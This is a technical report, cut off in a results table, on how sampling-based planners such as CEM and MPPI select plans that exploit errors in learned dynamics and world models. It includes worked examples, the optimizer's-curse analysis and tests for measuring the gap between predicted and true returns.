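# How sampling-based planners exploit errors in learned dynamics models

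## Planning by sampling in a learned model

Sampling-based planning is a family of methods for choosing the actions of a robot or another controlled system. The planner draws many possible action sequences at random, uses a model to predict where each would lead, scores the predictions, and acts on the sequences that score best. In control engineering, the model was traditionally a set of physical equations, but reinforcement learning researchers now often use a neural network trained on recorded data instead. The network gets some predictions wrong, and a sequence can score well simply because of such an error. A planner that acts on a sequence because of this inflated score is exploiting its model.

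### Rolling out and scoring a candidate

A learned dynamics model is a function $f$, nearly always a neural network, that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. In *Information Theoretic MPC Using Neural Network Dynamics* (2016), Williams, Wagener and colleagues trained one for driving a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Their network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It predicted the car's accelerations, which are integrated to get the next velocity and position. The first training data came from about 30 minutes of human driving. Such a network's predictions depend on what its training data covers. When the same group started a simulated quadrotor without any demonstration flights, the controller made no progress and kept crashing into the ground.

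Camera images carry far more detail than a controller needs. Many systems therefore use an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a vector called the latent state. The dynamics model then predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. Such a model is usually called a world model. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) jointly trains an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward predictor and a value network, alongside a policy network that proposes actions.

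A candidate is one action sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$, where $H$ is the planning horizon. The planner scores it like this:

1. Set $\hat s_0$ to the current state, or to its encoding.
2. For each step $t$ from 0 to $H-1$, compute the reward $r(\hat s_t, a_t)$ and the next state $\hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t)$.
3. Add up the rewards to get the predicted return:

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

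Only $\hat s_0$ comes from the real environment. From the second step on, the network takes its own output as input, so an early error carries into every later prediction. Many planners also discount later rewards and add a terminal value, a learned estimate of the return after step $H$.

Some tasks specify the goal with an image instead of a reward function. The planner then minimizes a cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) encodes the goal image and uses its distance in latent space from the plan's predicted outcome as the cost. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) sums that distance over every step of the rollout. On Two Rooms, a simulated navigation task, its planner reached the goal in 97% of trials, and the summed cost outperformed a cost on the final state alone by 8%. A cost is a return with its sign flipped,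 so what follows applies to both.

### Random shooting, CEM and MPPI

The simplest search is random shooting, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists as the basic option for nonlinear models such as neural networks:

1. Draw $N$ candidates from a fixed proposal distribution.
2. Roll out and score each one.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest $\hat R$.

Random sampling quickly becomes less likely to find a successful plan as plans grow longer. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with ten possible actions per step. Only one action leads forward, and the other nine end all chance of reward. With 1,000 random candidates, the probability of drawing a successful plan is about 0.63 for plans of three steps and about $10^{-7}$ for plans of ten. The model in this example is perfect,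 so the failures come only from the search.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) spends its samples better by moving the proposal distribution toward whatever has scored well so far. In the form that Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, describe, the proposal is a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ for each step of the plan:

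1. Start with $\mu_t = 0$ and $\sigma_t = 1$ for every step.
2. Draw $N$ candidates from the Gaussian.
3. Roll out and score each one.
4. Keep the $K$ candidates with the highest predicted returns, the elites.
5. Refit the Gaussian to the elites:

$$\mu_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a_t^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} \left(a_t^{(i)} - \mu_t\right)^2$$

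6. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of iterations.

The Gaussian usually narrows as it moves, so the late iterations search a small region very densely.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) has no cut-off between elites and the rest. Every candidate enters an average, with a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted return:

1. Start from a mean plan $\bar a_0, \dots, \bar a_{H-1}$.
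2. Draw $N$ noise sequences $\epsilon^{(i)}$ and form the candidates $a_t^{(i)} = \bar a_t + \epsilon_t^{(i)}$.
3. Roll out and score each one.
4. Compute the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\hat R_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\hat R_j/\lambda)}$$

5. Update the mean plan: $\bar a_t \leftarrow \bar a_t + \sum_i w_i\, \epsilon_t^{(i)}$.

The number $\lambda$ is the temperature. The best candidate dominates when $\lambda$ is low, and the weight spreads more evenly as $\lambda$ rises (*Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral*, 2025). Williams and colleagues derive the exponential form from an information-theoretic bound on the cost. Their version adds a term to the score that penalizes a candidate for noise that pushes further in the direction of the current plan. *GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) describes a version for latent world models that drops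 this term, repeats steps 2 to 5 several times, and refits the width of the noise along with the mean.

MPPI and CEM are closely related, and Murphy calls MPPI a version of CEM. CEM gives each of its $K$ elite candidates a weight of $1/K$ and the rest zero, while MPPI weights each candidate by a smooth function of its score. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, a single MPPI update becomes random shooting, because the best candidate takes all the weight.

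### The loop around the search

None of these planners carries out a whole plan before looking at the world again. They run inside a loop, model predictive control (MPC):

1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for a plan from that state.
3. Execute the first action, or the first few.
4. Shift the rest of the plan forward by one step, use it as the starting mean of the next search, and return to step 1.

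The shift in step 4, a warm start, is optional. V-JEPA 2 starts each search from zero mean and unit variance. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022), which introduced TD-MPC, reuses the shifted mean but resets the variance to a large value so that the search does not get stuck near the old plan.

The loop gives the controller feedback because each search starts from the state the system actually reached. Each search is still open-loop, because it fixes all later actions before the later states can be observed. In an example from Murphy, where the model is again correct, an open-loop planner gets a reward of 20, while an agent that observed the result of its first action before choosing the next could get 30.

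Implementations differ in what they execute, which matters when comparing a plan's predicted return with its true return. Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the first action of the highest-scoring candidate. The MPPI of Williams and colleagues executes the updated mean, a sequence that was never itself scored with the model. Chang and colleagues use a variant that averages candidates during the search but executes an action from a single elite, drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight.

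The time available to choose each action limits how many candidates a controller can score and how far ahead it can plan. Williams and colleagues' car planned 2.5 seconds ahead, 40 times a second, using 1,200 candidates each time. This required 4.8 million passes through the network every second. Chang and colleagues use six iterations of 512 candidates with a horizon of three steps, so their planner scores about 3,000 candidates to choose one action.

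### One update worked by hand

Suppose each plan is a single steering command between −1 and 1, and the model has scored five candidates. The table shows each candidate's weight under CEM with two elites and under MPPI at a low and a high temperature.

| Candidate | Action | Predicted return | CEM, $K=2$ | MPPI, $\lambda=1$ | MPPI, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.277 |
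| B | 0.4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.226 |
| C | 0.2 | 7 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.205 |
| D | −0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.168 |
| E | −0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.124 |
| New mean action | | | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Effective sample size | | | 2 | 1.39 | 4.69 |

For CEM, the elites are A and B. The new mean is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 and the new standard deviation is 0.25, so the next round of candidates mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.9.

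Calculating the MPPI weights at $\lambda = 1$ starts with subtracting the highest return from all five. This keeps the exponentials within the range a computer can handle and leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the fraction. The differences are 0, −2, −3, −5 and −8. Their exponentials are 1, 0.135, 0.050, 0.007 and 0.0003, which sum to 1.192, so A's weight is 1/1.192 = 0.839. At $\lambda = 10$, the differences become 0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.8, and even E has an eighth of the weight.

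The effective sample size puts this into one number:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals 1 when one candidate has all the weight and $N$ when all candidates have equal weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the squared weights sum to 0.718, so the effective sample size is $1/0.718 = 1.39$ and the weighted average is close to a copy of A. At $\lambda = 10$ it is 4.69 out of 5, and the mean moves to 0.29, pulled back by candidates that score poorly under the model.

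The temperature $\lambda$ has the same units as the return. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, $\lambda = 10$ would produce the weights in the $\lambda = 1$ column. A value of $\lambda$ from another task is therefore not very informative, and it is better to compare effective sample sizes.

### Two opposite meanings of "temperature"

In the formula above, $\lambda$ divides the return, so raising it evens out the weights. Some of the most widely used planners instead multiply the return by a temperature, which makes the weights sharper as the temperature rises. TD-MPC, for example, weights a candidate by $\exp(\tau \hat R)$ and calls $\tau$ the temperature. The MPPI planner in TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library, also multiplies the score by its temperature before taking the exponential (PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.planners.mppi*).

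| Source | Weight before normalizing | Candidates in the average | Raising the "temperature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | $\exp(-\text{cost}/\lambda)$ | all | evens the weights |
| Serra-Gomez and Moerland | $\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$ | all, or the best $K$ | evens the weights |
| Hansen and colleagues (TD-MPC) | $\exp(\tau \hat R)$ | best $K$ | sharpens the weights |
| Chang and colleagues | $\exp(\tau(\hat R - \max \hat R))$ | best $K$ | sharpens the weights |
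| PyTorch (TorchRL) | $\exp(\text{temperature} \times \text{advantage})$ | best $K$ | sharpens the weights |

(The advantage in the last row is the return minus a baseline. All candidates start from the same state and share the baseline, so it cancels.)

Since $\lambda = 1/\tau$, TD-MPC's default of $\tau = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 2$. Someone who wants even weights in the example and sets $\tau$ to 10, mistaking it for $\lambda$, gives B a weight of about two billionths, and the planner follows A alone. The TorchRL code also doesn't subtract the maximum score, so large scores can overflow the exponential.

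The table shows another departure from the textbook algorithm, in which TD-MPC and its relatives first select elites, as CEM does, and then apply exponential weights only to those elites. TD-MPC keeps 64 of 512 samples. With $K = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$ in the worked example, A gets a weight of 0.73 and B 0.27, and the new mean is 0.77. The effective sample size cannot exceed $K$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the hybrid approaches CEM and the mean approaches 0.65. C, D and E get zero weight at any temperature because they are not elites.

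The symbols are as inconsistent across papers as the word "temperature". *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) writes the MPPI temperature as $\beta$. In the pseudocode of Williams and colleagues, $\beta$ is the lowest cost in the batch, and elsewhere, including in this report, it is the weight of an uncertainty penalty. TD-MPC uses $\lambda$ for a coefficient in its training loss. TD-MPC2 has a second $\tau$, also called a temperature, which controls how sparse the latent states are and does not affect how candidates are weighted. The safest way to identify the temperature used for weighting is to find the line that computes the exponential.

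### Where these planners are in use

TD-MPC2 made planning with MPPI in a latent world model a standard tool for simulated control. Hansen and colleagues ran it on 104 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 of them. GEM-MPC extends this design by running two MPPI searches side by side, each with its own learned policy for proposing candidates, and executing the plan with the higher predicted return. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses MPPI with a learned world model for robot control and changes how the system learns its value estimates.

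A second line of work plans toward goal images. *DINO-WM* (2024) builds its world model on the features of a pretrained image network, and its appendix shows the frames the model predicted for a plan next to the frames observed when the plan was executed. V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, plans with CEM on physical Franka robot arms. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC needed fewer than 62 hours of unlabeled robot video in addition to its general video training, and no task reward.

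*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and plans quickly, though only over short horizons. Its successor, *LeWAM* (2026), also learns a distribution over actions and samples candidate actions from it. It plans about 32 times faster than CEM and succeeds on 89.7% of contact-rich tasks, compared with 28.6% for earlier models of its type. It still picks actions by scoring samples in a learned model, so it can still exploit that model's errors.

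### What counts as model exploitation

Write the predicted return of candidate $i$ as its true return plus an error:

$$\hat R_i = R_i + e_i$$

Model exploitation means choosing a candidate because its $e_i$ is large and positive, when the planner would have chosen a different one if the model had been right about that candidate. Suppose that in the worked example A's true return is 3 and the model is right about the other four. Random shooting picks A, whose predicted return is 10, and gets 3, while B would have earned 8. The return gap, which is the chosen plan's predicted return minus its true return, is 7. Bharadhwaj and colleagues name model exploitation as one of the main reasons for poor plans in model-based reinforcement learning.

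One can measure a model's ordinary prediction error on a dataset without running a planner. In the example, it averages only 1.4 over the five candidates. Much prediction error does not affect which plan the planner chooses. A model that overrates every candidate by 5 produces a return gap of 5, but it still ranks the candidates correctly and leaves the MPPI weights unchanged. Underrating a candidate can cause a loss without exploitation. If E would earn 12 and the model predicts 2, the planner misses the best plan, but the plan it chooses still earns the predicted return.

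A wrong reward is a separate problem from model error. The cost function for the dirt-track car had terms for speed, sideways sliding and leaving the track. By those terms, a lap driven in the wrong direction would score as well as one driven in the right direction. The prediction would be accurate and the return gap would be zero, so a better dynamics model would not help.

In some systems, it is harder to distinguish errors in the learned model from flaws in the cost function. A learned reward predictor or terminal value counts as part of the model, because its predictions can be contradicted by the reward actually collected. For planners that minimize the latent distance to a goal image, one can encode the real final image after execution and measure its distance to the goal. If the planner predicted a small distance but the real one is large, the search has exploited the dynamics model.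 If the real distance is also small but the task has failed, for example because the cup is not on the shelf, the fault lies in the cost function, because the encoder places two different situations close together.

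## Why the search selects the model's errors

The predicted return of a chosen plan tends to be too high even if the model's errors average zero across candidates. The planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted return, $\hat R_i = R_i + e_i$, where $R_i$ is the true return and $e_i$ is the model's error. Both a high true return and a positive error make a candidate more likely to be chosen, so the chosen candidate's error is positive on average.

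### The best of N candidates

The effect has a simple formula if true returns and errors are independent and normally distributed. Let the true returns have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and let the errors have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The predicted returns then have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal draws, the best of $N$ candidates has an expected predicted return of

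$$E[\hat R_{\text{best}}] = \bar R + m_N\,\sigma$$

Part of the lead $m_N\,\sigma$ is error. For normal variables, a candidate's expected error rises linearly with its predicted return, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predicted return. The covariance of $e_i$ and $\hat R_i$ is just $\sigma_e^2$, because the error is independent of the true return. So

$$E[e_i \mid \hat R_i] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\hat R_i - \bar R)$$

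Applying this to the best candidate splits its lead in two:

$$E[R_{\text{best}}] - \bar R = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma}, \qquad E[e_{\text{best}}] = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma}$$

The right-hand expression is the expected return gap. For $N = 300$, a common number of candidates in latent world models, $m_N$ is about 2.88. The table gives the results in units of $\sigma_R$.

| Error spread $\sigma_e$ | Predicted lead over an average candidate | True part | Error part | Share of error |
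|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 1 | 4.07 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 50% |
| 3 | 9.11 | 0.91 | 8.20 | 90% |

The share depends on the squares of the two spreads, so an error spread of 0.3 does little harm, while a spread of 3 makes the search almost worthless. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler (2006).

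Because of the curse, the chosen plan performs worse than predicted and worse than the plan a perfect model would have chosen. With an error spread of 1, the plan's predicted lead is 4.07 but its actual lead is 2.04, whereas a perfect model would have delivered 2.88. A designer who knew both spreads could remove the overestimate by halving every predicted lead, but the ranking would stay the same, so the planner would still execute the same plan.

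CEM keeps a group of elites instead of a single winner, but error makes up the same share of their lead over the average candidate. The top 30 of 300 candidates score, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead is error if the model's errors have the same spread as the true returns.

In this calculation, a longer search still improves the plan. Raising $N$ from 300 to 9,000 raises $m_N$ to about 3.8, and at an error spread of 1 the true part grows from 2.04 to 2.7. The return gap grows by the same amount. With real planners, a longer search doesn't always help. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found tasks on which further CEM iterations kept lowering the predicted cost while the true cost rose.

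### What makes real planners worse

A neural network makes similar errors on similar action sequences, whereas the calculation assumes that each candidate's error is independent. If the model overrates one candidate, it probably overrates the neighbors too, and refitting to the elites moves the whole proposal distribution toward these overrated sequences. Refitting can therefore accumulate errors over successive rounds, which it could not do if each round's candidates had new, independent errors.

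The distribution also tends to move to where the errors are larger. Reinforcement learning agents usually collect their training data while pursuing a task, so the data cluster around a few routes to the goal. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained models on such data from cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The models' error on states from across the whole state space quickly grew during training.

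The result changes a lot when error spreads differ between candidates. Suppose 270 of the 300 candidates are familiar to the model, with an error spread of 0.3, and the other 30 are unfamiliar, with a spread of 3. True returns have the same distribution in both groups. The best familiar candidate has an average predicted lead of 2.97, of which 2.72 is real. The best unfamiliar one has an average predicted lead of 6.46, of which only 0.65 is real. The planner therefore almost always picks an unfamiliar candidate, although only a tenth of the candidates are unfamiliar. Here, shrinking each predicted lead according to the candidate's own error spread would put the familiar candidate back on top. Uncertainty penalties rely on the same idea.

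Late in the search, the true differences between candidates also shrink. Moving a small distance $d$ away from the truly best plan changes the true return only in proportion to $d^2$. The model's error generally doesn't peak at the same plan, so it changes in proportion to $d$. Once the proposal distribution is narrow, the ranking of its candidates can therefore depend mostly on error.

Tian and colleagues observed a shift of this kind on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They executed 50 candidates from an iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at iteration 10, but this fell to 44% at iteration 20. Under the normal model, this means the spread of the errors rose from about 0.4 to 1.1 times the spread of the true costs.

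### Impossible states and contacts

Some states in a rollout could not occur in reality. Robot data often describe a state with more numbers than necessary, and physical constraints relate these numbers. In cartpole, for example, the state contains the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. A small prediction error can produce a sine of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.6, which no angle has. The recorded data contain no such states, so training barely constrains what the network predicts from them.

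*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes learned dynamics as random outside the set of possible states, and reports that planners very commonly exploit them. Physics simulators also drift out of this set, but they apply corrective forces to return to it. Adding noise to a learned model's training inputs can have a similar effect, because the model then learns to map slightly impossible states to possible ones. Without this noise, stochastic models failed at ball in cup, a task where the controller has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, but deterministic models trained to predict several steps ahead did well.

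Contacts are also difficult to model because they cause abrupt changes. When a ball hits a cup, its velocity changes suddenly, and a tiny change in the action can decide whether it hits at all. Networks tend to smooth out such jumps, so the model nearly always predicts the wrong outcome for some actions near the boundary between hitting and missing. The planner drops a candidate that the model wrongly predicts will collide, because it scores badly, but a candidate with a wrongly predicted free path may look like a shortcut.

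The planner of Lutter and colleagues found such a shortcut and tried to push the ball into the cup through the bottom. The model predicted collisions with the cup when the researchers gave it ordinary action sequences, and only the search found a sequence for which it predicted none. This took little optimization, since the planner scored just 200 candidates in a single round before each decision. On a simulated humanoid, which none of the models could predict well, the planner found actions that kept the body floating in midair.

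*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) describes the same problem in grasping. A robot arm had to move an object from one bin to another. The frames decoded from the model's predictions showed the arm picking up the object, but in the simulator the arm moved to the target without the object.

### Why a low prediction error does not prevent this

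Training usually minimizes a dynamics model's average error on recorded data, but an average can hide the errors that matter to a planner. Suppose a model is exact except for one in 1,000 action sequences, whose return it overrates by 10. Its average error is 0.01. A batch of 300 random candidates has a 26% chance of containing at least one of these sequences, and a batch of 9,000 almost certainly does. When a batch contains one and the candidates' true returns differ by much less than 10, the planner picks an overrated sequence.

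Lambert and colleagues call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Model-based reinforcement learning solves two optimization problems in turn:

$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_{0:H-1}} E_\theta\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is a model with parameters $\theta$ that predicts a probability distribution over next states. The training problem includes neither the reward nor the actions that the planner will later consider. Solving the training problem better therefore need not improve control.

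Researchers compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a running task. The models came from PETS, an algorithm that plans with CEM in an ensemble of networks. Models with a higher likelihood on expert trajectories tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the likelihood was computed on data covering the whole state space. During training, the reward for probabilistic models of cartpole peaked and then fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data.

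In their most direct experiment, they took a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can be accurate on validation data and still bad for planning, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models. The experiment also didn't measure a return gap. Some of the reward may have been lost because the altered model underestimated good plans, which is not exploitation.

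Later work has found the same mismatch with other models and measures:

- Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict more and more steps ahead. The mean squared error kept falling, but beyond a certain number of steps the reward fell too. For ball in cup, only a coarse time step led to a high reward, although its error was ten times that of finer ones. The model could be imprecise about where the ball bounced, as long as it didn't let the ball through the cup.
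- Terver and colleagues compared two ways of feeding actions into a world model on Wall. Both had identical training and validation losses on multi-step predictions. During planning, one of them occasionally led to extremely large actions and the other did not.
- Tian and colleagues traced exploitation on Wall to faulty labels. In the published data, the agent's recorded position changes only half as much as its position in the images. A model trained on these data had a normal validation loss but underestimated how far each action moved the agent, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large.

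The last case is especially awkward for anyone relying on validation data, because the validation data contained the same mistake.

Several groups have tried to bring the two objectives together. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the optimal trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance. Performance also dropped when the data were too close to that trajectory, because the model was not robust to the deviations that occur in practice. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and a policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the true expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement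 Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys these attempts.

For world models that plan toward a goal image, the mismatch extends to the cost function. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* points out that training rewards accurate prediction over a few steps, but the planner must correctly rank whole imagined futures by their progress toward the goal. Its method learns a measure of progress from the recorded trajectories. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

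### Sampling compared with gradient descent

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can also search without sampling. It starts from one action sequence $a$, computes how the predicted cost $\hat C$ changes with every action, and repeatedly moves the whole sequence downhill:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat C(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This uses far fewer rollouts than CEM. It is also how researchers construct adversarial examples, inputs that they optimize until a network misjudges them.

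Two groups have described CEM as more robust than gradient descent. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran both planners in DINO-WM on 50 trajectories of PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a target in a maze. They compared the predicted distance to the goal with the actual distance in the simulator. With gradient descent, the predicted distance fell but the actual distance did not, and the gap grew as the optimization went on. CEM had practically no gap, and they conclude that it "appears more robust to model error". Terver and colleagues call CEM "inherently more robust" in a passage about unfamiliar trajectories that cites this paper, and they add success rates.

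The table shows success rates in percent from both papers, with DINO-WM as the world model.

| Task | CEM, Agrawal and colleagues | Gradient, Agrawal and colleagues | CEM, Terver and colleagues | Gradient, Terver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 92 | 68 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| Wall | 82 | 80 | 64.1 | 0.1 |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 92 | 76 | 66.0 | 8.1 |
| Metaworld Reach (robot arm) | – | – | 44.8 | 62.2 |

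On Wall, gradient descent succeeds in 80% of trials in one paper and almost never in the other. Agrawal and colleagues replan during the task and include intermediate states in the cost, while Terver and colleagues execute a single plan on this task and score only its final state. Such choices evidently matter at least as much as the choice of optimizer.

Success rates also can't distinguish exploitation from a search that gets stuck. A stuck planner ends with a poor predicted cost, whereas exploitation produces a good predicted cost and a poor true one. Terver and colleagues attribute their gradient planner's failures to local minima, which are plans that no small change improves. On Wall, the planner drove the agent against the wall or to the edge of the image, where it stayed. On the arm task, where moving straight toward the goal works, the planner beat CEM. *CEM-GD* (2021) addresses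 local minima by using CEM to choose the starting points for gradient descent. Only the PointMaze measurement provides direct evidence about exploitation.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap they measured. Gradient descent may move smoothly into states unlike the training data, or the cost surface may be so rugged that the search ends in misleading minima. To test the first explanation, they executed the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and retrained the model on the results, but the gap did not shrink. They then narrowed the gap by training the model on inputs perturbed slightly to maximize its error, which smooths the cost surface. Gradient descent then solved 98% of PointMaze trials. The rugged surface is therefore the better explanation, at least on these tasks.

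CEM looks less robust on some tasks than on others. When Tian and colleagues tested it with DINO-WM, it lost none of the 50 PointMaze problems it had solved at some point in the search, but it lost 64 of 122 on Wall. The difference may come from how wide a range of plans the model overrates. If the range is very narrow, a few hundred random samples will probably miss it, and CEM moves its mean only when many elites lie in the same direction. Gradient descent, by contrast, can follow a slope into even a very narrow dip in the predicted cost. The labeling fault on Wall affects every large action, so random sampling finds it easily.

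## How to measure exploitation in a planner

A success rate cannot show whether a planner exploits errors in its model. The planner may fail because its search got stuck, or succeed despite exploiting an error because it replanned in time. Four tests are more informative. The first needs little more than a log file, but the later ones require executing many plans from the same starting state, so they are practical mainly in a resettable simulator.

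### Logging the return gap

To measure a plan's return gap exactly:

1. Roll out the sequence that the controller is about to execute and store its predicted return. With CEM and MPPI this is often the mean plan, which the search itself never scored.
2. Execute the whole sequence without replanning and add up the rewards.
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

A controller that replans will depart from the stored plan after a step or two, so the rewards it collects come from different actions than the ones in that plan. Its log is still useful if there is a baseline to compare it with. Replanning tends to improve on the rest of the old plan, so with a perfect model, the predicted return minus the collected return should be about zero or slightly negative.

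In an early systematic comparison, Lutter and colleagues (2021) logged the difference between predicted and observed reward on five simulated control tasks, using CEM with learned models and with the simulator itself as the model. Predicted reward often exceeded observed reward with the learned models, but rarely with the simulator. On the humanoid task, where the plans had the body floating in midair, the learned models' predictions were too high at almost every time step. The most common gap on the other four tasks was zero, and exploitation was worst where two moving bodies touch, as in ball in cup. Plotting all the gaps is useful because an average can hide a few large ones.

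A positive gap can also come from a harmless error that all candidates share. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) found that a constant shared by all candidates from the same state accounted for between 35% and 83% of the variance in the cost error of released world models. To correct for this, one can also execute some random candidates and subtract their average gap. In the steering example, subtracting the average gap of 1.4 from candidate A's gap of 7 leaves an excess of 5.6.

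For planners that minimize the distance to a goal image, the gap is the true distance minus the predicted distance. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Search or Scoring?* on 112 short simulated robot-arm tasks from Metaworld. CEM's candidate with the lowest predicted distance failed 68 of them. In all 68, the true distance was larger than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3.

### Running the same planner with a perfect model

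The second test keeps the planner and replaces the learned model with the true simulator. If the planner still fails, the problem is in the search, the horizon or the reward. If it succeeds, errors in the learned model caused the earlier failure.

Lutter and colleagues tuned the horizon, the number of candidates and the exploration noise on the simulator, then kept these settings for every learned model. Tuning on the learned model instead could lead to a weak search that hides the model's errors. They trained the models on 500 episodes per task, recorded at five stages of another agent's training, so the data ranged from random to expert movements. On a walking task, the planner earned 921 out of a possible 1,000 with the true model and 869 with an ensemble of deterministic networks. On a running task, it earned 590 and 465, respectively. No learned model was good enough to plan with on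 the humanoid.

This control measures all the harm from model errors, including cases where the planner passes over good plans because the model underestimates how well they would work. Watching the plans helps to distinguish these cases from exploitation. For example, a video of one plan made it easy to see the ball pass through the bottom of the cup.

If no simulator is available, an action sequence known to work, such as a human demonstration, can partly replace it. The tester scores this sequence with the planner's own model and cost. If its predicted cost is lower than that of every candidate the planner tried, Jia and colleagues call the failure a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the sequence if it had sampled it. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure, because a failing candidate has a predicted cost at least as low as that of the working sequence.

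With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures on Push-T and 19 of 25 on Wall were search failures. On Metaworld, all 67 failures of CEM's mean plan were scoring failures. The known solution had a true cost of zero, but the model predicted 0.58 for it and 0.32 for CEM's choice. Scoring failures include exploitation, where the model predicts too low a cost for the chosen plan, but they can also occur when it predicts too high a cost for the known solution. Both errors occurred on Metaworld.

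The diagnosis also responds to the quality of the model. Storing the DINO-WM predictor's weights with fewer bits raised the share of scoring failures on 32 development tasks from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. Push-T and the planner were unchanged.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

If a longer search makes the plan worse while its predicted cost keeps improving, the search is exploiting the model or the cost function. Tian and colleagues built a test on this idea:

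1. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual budget, and save its plan after every iteration.
2. Execute each saved plan from the same starting state.
3. Count the problems that at least one of these plans solves.
4. Among these, count the problems that the final plan fails.

The adversarial rate is the second count divided by the first. A planner gets no penalty for problems it never solves, so the rate measures only how often the search abandons a good plan after finding one.

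They applied the test to released latent world models. The planner was CEM with 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 iterations, and it executed the mean plan. On Wall with DINO-WM, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when they extended the search to 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. With three times as many candidates per iteration, the final success was 0.45, which was not a significant gain.

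The decline was smaller for LeWorldModel. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task with a door. These net changes understate how many plans the search spoiled, because later iterations also solved some new problems. On Cube, the final plan failed on 25 of the 152 problems that an earlier plan had solved.

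The table lists the results for CEM. JEPA-WM is the family of world models that Terver and colleagues released, and Reacher is a task in which a two-joint arm must reach a target.

| World model | Task | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 |
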